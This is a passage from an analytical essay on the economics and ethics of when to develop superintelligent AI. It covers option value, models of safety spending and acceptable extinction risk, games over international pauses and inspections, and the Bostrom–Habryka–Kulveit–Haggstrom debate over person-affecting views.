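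Option value depends on three conditions, which the OECD lists as uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. Fisher points out that postponing a decision has value only if we learn something in the meantime, and that information is useless to someone who can no longer postpone. The OECD adds that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too, as when a firm buys equipment that has only one use. The deaths that Bostrom counts against delay are an irreversible harm of waiting.

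Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher also assumed that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. If the only way to learn about a technology is to build some of it, waiting teaches us nothing about it, and a small trial may keep the most options open. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the case for flexibility holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

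In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock apply the idea to AI policy. They call the case for radical efforts to keep options open "overwhelmingly strong" for anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible. A formal model gives a rough sense of how much waiting this principle might justify.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which every industry chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster that damages the industries using it, and some of them cannot switch back. In the numerical example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. If one is, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the industries that have adopted the new technology by then cannot switch back.

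Each year without a disaster is evidence that none is coming. Under Bayes' rule, an initial 20% probability of disaster falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and to about 3% after 40. An industry should adopt the new technology once this year's extra output exceeds the product of the chance of disaster this year, the chance of being stuck with the technology, and the discounted loss that would follow.

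If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, full adoption takes about 40 years. If it improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption takes almost 60. By the same formula, the first adoption comes after about 18 years in the slower case and about 9 in the faster one. A faster-improving technology should therefore start to spread earlier and finish later. It would finish later because damage grows with the technology's power, so the industries where misuse would do most harm have more to lose. In industries where the damage would be smaller than the output, faster improvement speeds up adoption.

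The wait is long partly because the two technologies are equally good at first, which means society loses nothing by waiting in the early years. A bigger assumption is that society learns equally fast however many industries use the technology, which is Hanemann's condition again. Acemoglu and Lensman defend it by arguing that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They also say that if early use speeds up learning, it may be better to experiment in a few industries.

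In the model, people also survive the disaster. The planner then switches back wherever possible and continues, which fits disinformation or cyberattacks better than extinction. With an existential risk, the planner would have to learn from warnings short of the disaster, and the model includes none.

### Paying to reduce the danger

A decision-maker may also be able to make the technology safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that somebody will develop AI and asks how much to spend on preventing it from killing everyone. He calls this question complementary to the one in his 2024 paper, which was how much risk to accept in return for faster growth.

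In the model, a typical person has income y, spends x of it on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, c. The risk of extinction, δ(x), falls as spending rises. It is a one-off risk that comes at the end of a period of about ten years, and anyone who survives goes on to a future worth V. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

where u is the value of consumption now and β discounts the future. At the best level of spending,

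u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

The left side is the value of one more dollar of consumption today. The right side is the amount by which that dollar lowers the risk, times the value of the future it protects. Writing s for the share of income spent on safety, Jones rearranges this condition into a product of three things:

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, which is about 180 years of average consumption at about $56,000 a year. Jones regards a 1% risk and an effectiveness of 0.01 as cautious assumptions. On these figures, it would be worth spending about 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8% of GDP on safety.

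The full calculation's baseline assumes that spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This is much higher than the rough calculation's 1.8% because effectiveness is 0.275 at the baseline solution, more than 27 times the rough figure.

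| Change to the baseline | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| The risk comes after 20 years instead of 10 | 10.2 |
| Count one future generation as large as the present one | 29.5 |

All the rows except the last count only people alive today. But spending is not always worthwhile, and Jones derives a simple approximate test for when it is. The test multiplies the fraction of removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years available, and what people would pay, in years of GDP, to eliminate all of the removable risk. If the product is below 1, it is best to spend nothing. In the baseline it is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the product would be 0.3, and the best spending would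 be zero.

Jones also runs the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges, such as a risk anywhere from 0 to 2%. The best level of safety spending averages 8.1% of GDP. It is zero in 33.1% of the runs and averages about 12% in the rest. The overall average depends on the ranges, and nobody has measured how much risk a year's GDP would remove. The result is still useful to someone who thinks a 1% risk is too small to bother with, because at ordinary values of life that person would also have to believe that safety spending achieves very little.

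A spending option also changes the advice about launching. Suppose the government in the Launch/Wait example cannot learn the truth but can give up 1 point to halve the danger before launching. This option scores 10 × (1 − p/2) − 1 = 9 − 5p, where p is the starting risk. The government should now launch immediately if p is below 20%, take the precaution and then launch if p is between 20% and 75%, and wait if p is above 75%. Without this option, it should launch only if p is below 54%.

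### When a rival can move

Everyone in Jones's model spends the same amount on safety, and Acemoglu and Lensman's planner chooses for every industry. Both papers note that real developers would behave differently. Jones thinks the outcome without government intervention is almost certainly inefficient, because AI companies' decisions affect so many other people. Acemoglu and Lensman calculate that firms adopt the technology too early when they bear only part of the damage. A government can correct its own firms' behaviour with taxes or rules, but it can't impose them on another country.

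In the Launch/Wait example, suppose a rival has a 50% chance of launching the same technology if the government waits. Waiting then scores 3 instead of 6 in the dangerous column. If it still scores 3 in the benign column, launching is better whenever the probability of danger is below 70%. The government would now accept a higher probability of danger than before, even though it has no new reason to think the technology is safe. If both countries could pause together, and inspections took 1 point off each country's score, pausing would score 5 in the dangerous column and 2 in the benign column. Launching would then be best only if the probability of danger was below 62%.

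Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies a case in which one country leads in AI and another follows six months behind. The follower makes about 81% of its initial progress by copying the leader's methods and the rest through its own research. If the leader pauses alone, there is less and less left to copy, so the follower takes 12 months to catch up. Some domestic safety rules lower the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe but raise the risk for the world as a whole, because they slow the leader late in development, when a follower that catches up would also have very capable systems.

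The chance of a catastrophe somewhere is 80% if both countries race. It falls to 29% if the leader pauses alone for 12 months and to 27% if both pause for that long. A joint pause can last longer, and at 24 months the risk is 7%. But these figures depend on the assumption that the danger from both countries ends as soon as one of them reaches the final level of capability, perhaps because the winner steps in to stop the other. If the second country carries on, a 24-month joint pause leaves the risk at 79%. What happens after the first country finishes may therefore matter more for policy than the length of the pause.

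The paper then models whether rivals would keep to a joint pause. Each country scores 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly advances and the other does not respond in time, the first scores 3.2 and the second 0.6. If an inspector catches the cheat in time, the race resumes and the cheat scores 1.0. Cheating no longer has a higher expected score than pausing once the chance of being caught in time is about 32%, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5.

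That chance depends on how long the other country has to respond. Chips keep accumulating during the pause, so a secret programme could catch up faster the later it started. The time it needs falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two years. Inspections have to become more intensive to compensate, but neither country will accept inspections that cost it more than the 1.5 points it gains from cooperating. In Gan's example, they reach that limit at month 18.9. Halving the cost of inspections delays this to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. The paper considers a plan by the AI Futures Project that calls for a five-year pause.

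Gan says no evidence guides the values countries place on survival and control, so the dates are only illustrative. The game also treats a temporary lead as decisive. In the same calibration, a follower that cheated throughout a 36-month pause would overtake the leader, but the leader would still finish first after restarting. The more general finding, that a pause in research becomes harder to police while the stock of chips keeps growing, would hold for many other values.

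### Could a global halt happen?

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for a much longer halt, possibly lasting decades, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, monitored those above 10²², and restricted research into better algorithms. Developers had already used more than 10²⁴ operations to train some models available in 2025.

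Their case that this is feasible rests mainly on hardware. Frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which few companies can make. Intelligence agencies and inspectors could find existing chips and track new ones. No one would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. They expect most other countries to follow the two leading powers, with access to AI infrastructure as an incentive and sanctions for those that refuse.

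Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist, and that better algorithms or more widely available hardware could defeat the monitoring if governments wait too long. They also accept that the treaty would mean giving up some of AI's benefits and America's lead, and that inspections could leak secrets. They estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months, and a deal between the United States and China without global enforcement perhaps a couple of years.

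Opponents think the world would end up with one of those weaker versions. In the discussion of *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the author predicts that campaigners will fail to win enough international support, and will then either settle for a pause by too small a coalition or get no pause at all. Another objection is that safety researchers need larger models to work on, though several people in the same discussion dispute this.

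Supporters of a halt complain that critics attack an option nobody has proposed. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, says in *Open Thread 427* that public debate has mostly got stuck on the false claim that a pause must be unilateral. An earlier post, *Open Thread 424*, advertised a protest in March 2026 to ask AI companies to promise to stop if every other company in the world did the same. A company that made this promise would lose nothing if the others refused, so its row in the table is quite different from the row for stopping alone. But the promise would achieve nothing if even one company held out.

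The evidence on hardware shows that a halt could be checked, at least for now, but it gives little reason to expect governments to agree to one. Persuading people of the danger might not be enough to win their support. In *Simulating the rest of the political disagreement*, a supporter of a global halt lasting ten years or more admits wrongly assuming that anyone who roughly shared the diagnosis would join the campaign.

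### Could a halt end?

The opposite worry is that a pause might become permanent. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* describes how governments might ban advanced AI outright if people came to fear it as they now fear human cloning and inherited genetic engineering, or might introduce a temporary pause and never lift it. It also notes that some people concerned about AI have ethical views that would justify very long delays. In a paper from two decades earlier, Bostrom calculated that a delay of more than 10 million years could be worthwhile if it cut existential risk by one percentage point.

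Supporters reply that a realistic global pause would have no fixed length, and that governments would end it once they agreed either that AI was safe or that the risk was worth taking. Such a pause would be reversible in principle, but any power with a veto could keep it in place. In the game in Gan's paper, by contrast, the pause becomes harder to sustain every month. Countries might never find a reason to end a pause if they trusted each other's inspections, but might abandon it before researchers had learned much if they did not.

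The "Learn first" row can include the chance that the pause becomes permanent. If the technology is benign but the pause never ends, the government gets 3 − 1 = 2 instead of 9. Launching is then better than learning first if the chance of permanence is above about 4% at a 20% danger, or above 33% at a 40% danger. People who think AI is fairly safe therefore have good reason to care about how a pause would end, while people who think it is very dangerous can accept a substantial chance that the pause would be permanent.

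### How many good options people miss

Research on decision-making suggests that short lists of options deserve suspicion. *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives* (Siebert and Keeney, 2015) reports five studies of decisions that mattered to the people making them. When the full set of options was not obvious, people thought of fewer than half of those worth considering, and the options they missed were on average as good as the ones they found. Prompting them with their own objectives helped them produce more and better options.

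Organisations seem to have a similar problem. Nutt (1999), in *Surprising but true*, examined 356 decisions by managers in the United States and Canada and concluded that about half had failed. In 37% of cases, managers began with a ready-made idea. Only 42% of decisions that began with a ready-made idea were in full use after two years, compared with 58% of those in which managers first set an objective and then searched for ways to meet it. One air-conditioning company that began with a ready-made idea spent eight years trying to make a part for a solar heat pump and never looked for another design. According to strategy+business' *Smarter Executive Decision Making Is Within Reach*, Nutt found that only 29% of organisations considered more than one alternative.

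Nutt counted a decision as a success if the organisation put it to use and kept using it, so a completed merger counted even if it lost money. Managers who set objectives may also have been better managers in other ways. And neither body of research covered economists or philosophers building models, who often leave options out deliberately to keep the mathematics manageable. Still, the findings suggest a simple check: writing down what the decision-maker wants before listing what they could do. A government that began by stating that it wanted the benefits of AI and a low risk of extinction would probably think of testing, safety spending and a joint pause fairly quickly, but it might not if it began by asking whether to launch.

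### When extra options mislead

Adding options can also make the advice worse if the government can't actually choose them. Anyone can add a row called "build safe AI immediately" and score it 10 in both columns, and it will beat everything else. A treaty that everyone obeys and that ends on the day researchers solve the safety problem would score almost as well. Such rows distract from the government's real choices, and whoever added them can accuse others of ignoring the best option.

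Part of the problem is that these rows describe outcomes. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky rejects the choice between gambling on AI now and never having it, which is a fair objection to a two-row model. But he says the true choice is between "rushing recklessly ahead and killing everyone" and taking the time to do the job properly. Those options already include catastrophe and success, so no uncertain outcome is left to assign a probability to. Advocates of speed make the same mistake when they compare a pause that goes badly with a launch under reliable control.

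A government can propose a treaty, pay for inspections and offer to stop if others do, but it cannot guarantee that the treaty will work. The row should therefore be "seek a treaty", with a probability q of success. Suppose that seeking a treaty lowers the score by 1 point, that success lets the government learn the truth and act on it, and that somebody launches anyway if the attempt fails. Seeking a treaty then scores 9 − 10p + 6pq, which is better than launching at once when pq is greater than 1/6. The treaty would need at least an 83% chance of success to be worth seeking if the danger, p, is 20%, and at least a 42% chance if the danger is 40%.

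## How the value placed on outcomes sets the acceptable risk

A government that has listed every realistic action still has to score the outcomes, and its scores can change the model's advice as much as leaving out an action can. In one economic model, raising the risk-aversion parameter (written θ or γ) from 1 to 2 lowers the highest acceptable risk of extinction from 45% to 0.001%. This parameter sets how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The modeller also has to decide whose welfare to count, and that choice explains most of the difference between Bostrom's early papers and the 2026 analysis of when to launch superintelligence.

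### Why unlimited wealth can have limited value

Most growth models of AI use a utility function with constant relative risk aversion, written θ. "Relative" means that people judge gambles by the share of their consumption at stake, and "constant" means that rich and poor judge them alike. Someone with θ = 1 will accept a gamble with even odds of doubling their consumption or losing up to half of it. Someone with θ = 2 will risk losing only up to a third.

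Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, write the function as

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ)

and use the logarithm of C when θ is exactly 1. C is consumption as a multiple of a subsistence minimum, so utility is zero at C = 1, the same score as death.

| Consumption (C) | Utility at θ = 1 | θ = 1.5 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
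| 8 | 2.08 | 1.29 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 1.94 | 0.999 |
| Unlimited | unlimited | 2 | 1 |

At θ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same 0.69 to utility, so enough doublings can outweigh any loss. At θ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so the gains of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on never total more than 1. In general, each doubling adds 2^(1−θ) times as much as the last. When θ is above 1, this factor is below 1, so the gains shrink towards zero and utility can never exceed 1/(θ − 1).

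If utility has an upper limit, so does the risk worth taking for wealth. A person at C = 10 with θ = 2 already has 90% of the highest possible utility, and so should refuse a gamble on unlimited wealth if the chance of dying is above 10%. At θ = 1.5 the limit is 32%. At θ = 1 utility has no upper limit, so enough wealth would justify any risk short of certain death.

### Jones's dilemma

In the simplest model in Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year society uses it. Society chooses how long to run the AI before switching it off for good and keeping the gains.

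In Jones's model, one more year of AI adds 10% to consumption but brings a 1% chance of losing everything, an expected loss of 1% of the value of life. The gain and the loss are equal when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, so society should stop at that point. Jones starts from a ratio of about six. This ratio rises as people get richer, and it rises much faster when γ is high.

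| Risk aversion | Years of AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| γ = 2 | 4.5 | 1.6-fold | 4% |
| γ = 3 | 2.4 | 1.3-fold | 2% |

With γ = 1, society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer, but with γ = 2 it stops using the AI after less than five years. The annual risk matters just as much. If it were 2% instead of 1%, society should stop once a year of life was worth five years' consumption. A year of life is already worth six, so society should not switch the AI on, whatever the value of γ.

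Jones then treats extinction as a one-off risk and allows for AI improving medicine as well as growth. A planner adds up the utility of everyone who will ever live, giving less weight to later years. The results below use Jones's formula with a 2% discount rate, 2% growth without AI, and a population that is stable until AI lowers the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year.

| What AI brings | Acceptable risk at γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
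|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 36% | 5% | 2% |
| Unlimited growth | anything below 100% | 7% | 3% |
| 10% growth and half the mortality | 59% | 29% | 27% |

A cautious planner would accept at most two percentage points of extra risk to move from 10% growth to unlimited growth, but about 25 to halve the death rate. The ceiling on utility does not limit the value of longer lives, because they add years at a good standard of living rather than more luxury within each year. With fewer deaths, the population grows by 0.5% a year, which lowers the effective discount rate from 2% to 1.5%. This makes the future worth a third more, so the planner would accept a 25% risk of losing it even if consumption did not rise.

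This explains why risk aversion changes Bostrom's results so little. The benefit in that analysis is almost all extra life, and the middle setting of γ, 0.26, is below 1 and applies to lifespan instead of consumption. In the choice between 40 years of life and 1,400, it lowers the now-or-never threshold only from 97% to about 93%.

The same arithmetic can produce alarming advice. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, but AI that doubles lifespans and multiplies incomes could presumably affect births too. If population growth rose enough to lower the effective discount rate to 0.5%, the acceptable risk at γ = 2 would be 77%, and it would approach 100% as the effective rate approached zero. The planner becomes this reckless partly because the model assumes that AI must be developed now or never. If humanity could develop AI safely a century later, refusing it today would not prevent those future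 people from existing.

### Where 0.001% comes from

Growiec and Prettner compare a world without an AI takeover, where consumption grows at 1.75% a year, with one where AI runs the economy and growth is far faster. They discount the future, add up utility on both paths, and find the probability of immediate extinction that would make the two equal. If growth reaches 30% and the discount rate is 3%, the acceptable risk is about 45% at θ = 1, 0.28% at θ = 1.5 and 0.001% at θ = 2. (One sentence in the paper prints the middle figure as 0.0028%, but the table beside it gives 0.0028, which is 0.28%.)

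These thresholds are far lower than Jones's at the same level of risk aversion. At θ = 2, Jones's planner would accept a risk of several per cent for faster growth alone. The thresholds differ mainly because the models' utility scales have different zero points.

All three published thresholds follow from the formula if today's consumption is about 47,000 times the subsistence minimum. A rich country's yearly consumption per person is close to 47,000 dollars, which would put the minimum at about one dollar a year. When θ is 2, a person that far above the minimum gains almost nothing from consuming more. The same assumption implies a value for life, because the function also determines how much consumption people would give up for another year of life. The last column gives the results when that value is instead held at six years of consumption, as in Jones.

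| θ | Published threshold | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Threshold if that value is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 8% |

Nobody behaves as if a year of life were worth 47,000 years of consumption. People drive to work and take dangerous jobs for modest extra pay, and economists infer values closer to Jones's from such choices. With a realistic value of life, risk aversion still lowers the threshold a great deal, from 59% to 8%. That is about a sevenfold fall, compared with the published fall of about 40,000-fold.

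The thresholds also include only one benefit of AI, faster growth. Growiec and Prettner note that their discount rate can be read as already net of population growth. If AI halved mortality, as it does in Jones's model, that rate would fall from 3% to 2.5%, and the threshold at θ = 2 would rise from 0.001% to about 17%, even with the original zero point. The 0.001% figure is therefore the risk that a prudent society would accept for extra consumption alone, if it already had practically all the consumption it could enjoy, and not the risk it would accept for all of AI's benefits.

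The discount rate has a more uneven effect. Lowering it from 3% to 1% raises the threshold at θ = 1 from 45% to about 69%, because a more patient planner gives more weight to the gains from decades of 30% growth. At θ = 1.5 the threshold stays between 0.2% and 0.3%, because growth adds so little utility at any date. At θ = 0.7, which the paper also considers, 30% growth raises utility faster than a 3% discount rate reduces it, so total utility is infinite and any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable.

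Growiec and Prettner prefer a θ above 1 because most studies of individuals find one, but they warn against relying on it too heavily. In their model, θ represents both how evenly people like to spread consumption over time and how much risk of extinction they would accept, and nobody knows whether these two preferences are related. They also point out that a few political leaders and company heads may make the decision, and that the careers of such people suggest they are unusually willing to take risks. A θ below 1 might predict what those people will do, but that doesn't justify using it to advise everyone else.

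Growiec and Prettner also question treating the death of a species like the death of a person. A family or a people can survive the loss of some members by having children, so evolution may have made us more afraid of dangers that strike everyone at once. They suggest representing this extra fear with a higher discount rate. In their formula, however, raising the rate from 3% to 5% only lowers the threshold from 45% to 34% at θ = 1, and hardly changes it at θ = 1.5. Someone who thinks extinction is much worse than eight billion separate deaths needs a model that gives extinction a separate value.

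### Counting people who do not exist yet

Bostrom's early work placed an enormous value on humanity's future. *Astronomical Waste* (2003) takes an impersonal view, on which the welfare of all possible future people counts, and starts from the number of people who could live if humanity settled other star systems. For a utilitarian, safety matters more than speed because the future could last billions of years, even though every year of delay loses lives that could have begun sooner. If the future lasts one billion years, reducing the risk of losing it by one percentage point is worth 1% of that time, or 10 million years of delay.

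*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) argues that even tiny reductions in existential risk have enormous expected value, without assuming space travel. If Earth can support a billion people for another billion years, and each life lasts about a century, there could be 10¹⁶ future lives. Lowering existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then save 100 million lives in expectation. Whether anyone should act on such a small probability depends on the decision rule.

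The 2026 analysis counts only people now alive, instead of all these people. Its planner loses about 2.5% of the beneficiaries with each year of waiting. A planner who cared about a future of a billion years would lose a billionth of it each year, and would keep waiting as long as a year of research removed more risk than that and nothing else was likely to destroy humanity in the meantime. Bostrom had already observed in his 2003 paper that a utilitarian who counts only existing people has more reason to hurry, since those people must live long enough to benefit.

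### Thorstad's challenge and the time of perils

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that future people count fully, and still denies that reducing existential risk must have astronomical value. In the simplest of Thorstad's models, every century that humanity survives is worth v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is

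v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If r is 20%, the future is worth 0.8/0.2 = 4 centuries.

Now suppose that somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves all later risks alone. The chance of surviving this century rises from 1 − r to 1 − r + fr. Those who survive get this century's value, v, plus a future worth v(1 − r)/r, which together make v/r. The improvement is therefore worth

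fr × v/r = fv

The risk r cancels out, so cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk was 20% or 2%. A higher risk means there is more to prevent, but it also shortens the future being protected, and the two effects offset each other exactly. Even eliminating this century's risk would be worth only one century. On these assumptions, reducing a 20% risk to 19% is worth 5 years of civilisation at its present value, instead of the 10 million years in *Astronomical Waste*.

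If later centuries are better than earlier ones, the benefit of reducing this century's risk is larger, but still not astronomical. If the value of a century grows in proportion to its number (v, 2v, 3v and so on), the benefit is fv/r. With a 20% risk per century and a cut of a tenth in this century's risk, that is half of this century's value. If value grows with the square of the number, the benefit is 4.5 times this century's value. In both cases the benefit is smaller when r is higher, so someone who expects high risk in all future centuries has less reason to spend on reducing it in this one.

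The usual reply is that the risk will not stay constant, because humanity is passing through a "time of perils" and can expect a long and safe future if it survives. The table uses Thorstad's method to show the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth when the risk starts at 20% a century and later drops.

| How long the perils last | Risk per century afterwards | Value of the cut, in centuries |
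|---|---|---|
| For ever | 20% | 0.1 |
| 2 centuries | 1% | 1.6 |
| 20 centuries | 0.01% | 3 |
| 2 centuries | 0.01% | 160 |

The astronomical values return only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is extremely low. Even a drop from 20% to 1% leaves the value of the cut at less than two centuries.

Aschenbrenner's work on growth offers one reason to expect such a drop. Humanity can already build weapons that could end it, but is not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. As people become richer, they care less about extra consumption and more about staying alive, so spending on safety should rise and the risk should eventually fall. In the later version with Trammell, humanity escapes extinction only if the share of output that people consume rather than give up for safety falls towards zero fast enough. Thorstad doubts that such arguments support a fall in risk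 as fast and as deep as the table requires. Countries may not cooperate on protection as they grow richer, and a small group with a cheap weapon could undo everyone else's efforts.

Bostrom suggests that an aligned superintelligence, one whose goals fit human interests, could help prevent wars, counter engineered diseases and make the world more stable. If so, a safe launch would be another way to end the time of perils. This strengthens the impersonal case for getting the launch right, but weakens the case for putting it off indefinitely, because the existing risk would continue through every century of waiting. Given Thorstad's result, the impersonal view doesn't justify waiting 10 million years for one percentage point unless there is a time of perils, and even then the planner has to ask whether the perils are likely to end without AI.

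### How much weight on the future changes the date

The person-affecting and impersonal views are the ends of a range, and the 2026 model can show what happens in between. Take its basic version, which maximises expected years of life, E(t), for people now alive, and add a term for the survival of humanity:

E(t) + B × (1 − p(t))

Here p(t) is the risk that a launch t years from now causes extinction, and B is the value of having future generations at all, measured in years of life per person now alive. The calculation below assumes that nothing else destroys humanity during the wait and that the delay does not make later generations worse off. The starting risk is 50%, and research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year.

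| Value of future generations (B) | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| None, as in Bostrom | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 1,400 years | 17 years | 8% |
| 14,000 years | 39 years | 0.8% |
| 140,000 years | 67 years | 0.04% |

In the second row, all possible future people combined count for as much as the benefit a successful launch would bring the present generation. That weight is very small by the standards of the 2003 paper, but it still adds more than seven years to the wait and cuts the accepted risk by more than half. Counting the 2013 paper's 10¹⁶ lives in full would extend the wait to about 150 years, by which time nobody now alive would be left to benefit.

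A commenter on Bostrom's online post reran the model and reached a similar result in a different way. The commenter supposed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. With a 20% starting risk and the same pace of research, the launch moves from 8 months away to 11 years away. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, and by the model's formula the risk at launch falls from about 19% to 6%. The method is crude, as the commenter says, because it fixes the size of the sacrifice without considering what the sacrifice achieves. The average of 1,008 years also hides how unevenly the delay affects people, since at Bostrom's death rate about a quarter of those now alive would die before the launch.

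### "Fancy dress-up work"

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where Bostrom posted the paper, objected to its premise. If you assume that humanity should gamble as much as necessary on immortality for the present generation, and that only AI can provide it, you will conclude that humanity should gamble on AI. Habryka wrote that the ethical framework "trivially overdetermines the answer" and that "the rest is just fancy dress-up work". Any earlier generation that reasoned this way would have staked the future on whatever faint hope of immortality it had, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

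Bostrom answered that the premise is in the paper's title, which ends with "Mundane Considerations for Existing People". He thinks the premise could be part of a more plausible view, or one party in a "moral parliament", where several ethical theories share influence over a decision. Philosophers often work out what follows from a position they do not hold. Bostrom's earlier papers did the same for the impersonal view, which he thinks is even further from how governments decide.

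That last claim led to a long argument over what people care about. Habryka pointed to rules on nuclear waste and climate change that look many decades ahead, and predicted that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived out happy lives. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on amenities for current citizens than on such rules, and may harm later generations on balance by leaving them large debts. Another participant cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked in the plainest way, did not find extinction uniquely bad. The same researchers found that more people did after being asked to think about the long-term consequences. On this evidence, people put some weight on humanity's survival, but much less than it gets in the 2013 paper. The middle rows of the table above fit that description better than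 the top row or a wait of 150 years.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, made the more precise objection that existing people want more than long and healthy lives for themselves. They also want their children to be happy, they want the world not to end, and they want to live in a world they can understand. A model that leaves out future people altogether could still count these wishes, because the people who have them are alive now. The B in the formula could stand for such a wish just as well as for the welfare of future generations. The early launch dates therefore depend on the premise that existing people care only about the length and quality of their own lives, which does not follow from counting only existing people.

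Bostrom accepted part of this. He wrote that concern for children favours a later launch, but concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one, and he expects the two roughly to cancel out. He also suggested that AI might make the world easier to understand by explaining it better. He thought the wish that the world should not end belonged in a separate analysis of how to minimise existential risk, which he had "lamely" set aside for possible future work. This last reply is the weakest. Love for parents can offset love for children, but hardly anybody wants humanity to die out, so nothing offsets the wish that it should survive.

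### What people would agree to

Haggstrom doubts that ordinary people share even the narrower values in the model. He expects that an average person, asked what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for a life of a thousand years, would react with disbelief rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. An advocate of the model could say that such people misunderstand their own interests. Haggstrom calls that paternalism, and rejects the kind that would accept a 95% chance of killing everyone to offer people long life.

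The paper does discuss one version of this doubt, which Bostrom calls the "full cup" view. It holds that dying before about 70 is bad, but living far beyond that age is not much better. Anyone who held this view would want a much later launch, because launching early would risk the normal lifespan of the young when few people would have centuries to gain. Bostrom rejects the view and suggests that extra years seem unattractive only because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people want to go on living, but it does not show that they would risk everyone else's life for several more centuries.

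Haggstrom also demands consent. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, and he concedes that this may be too much to ask, but requiring the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population seems reasonable to him for the most momentous act in history. He finds it shocking that the paper never mentions consent. The comparison with surgery makes the omission more noticeable, because a heart patient decides for himself, whereas a launch would affect eight billion people, including those who refused.

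Kulveit had similarly complained that the paper puts a utilitarian planner in the patient's place. Bostrom replied that a patient who makes the final decision can still use an analysis of the options, and that one can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. He also expects the actual decision process to be neither ideal nor fully legitimate. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't settle when anyone may act on the result. This matters because, in the model, someone with 10 years left and someone with 60 want launches more than a decade apart, so no date could have everybody's agreement.

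### A chance that everyone dies, or the certain death of most

A commenter raised a different objection, to a footnote in the paper where Bostrom writes that p(doom) can stand for the expected share of the population that dies when superintelligence is launched. The commenter compared two deals. In the first, there is a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years. In the second, 97% of people certainly die and the remaining 3% live for 1,400 years. The now-or-never model scores the two deals equally, although most people would find deliberately sacrificing 97% of humanity monstrous. The first deal looks even worse to anyone who cares at all about the future, because it will probably leave nobody, whereas the survivors of the second could rebuild.

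Bostrom replied that the 97% figure marks where life expectancy stops rising, and that he never called a risk of that size acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting a technology develop, even when the numbers match. He also said that although a lottery gives everyone the same chance, it leaves some people with centuries of life and others with nothing, which matters to people who care about equal outcomes.

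Each point is reasonable, but the last two rely on values that the model leaves out, which was the commenter's complaint. Making people more risk-averse about their own lives would not change the comparison, because each person faces the same odds in both deals. Only a separate value for humanity's survival, like B, makes the gamble worse than the sacrifice. The objection therefore shows that expected years of life are not enough to compare a disaster that some people survive with one that nobody does, but it does not refute the person-affecting view.

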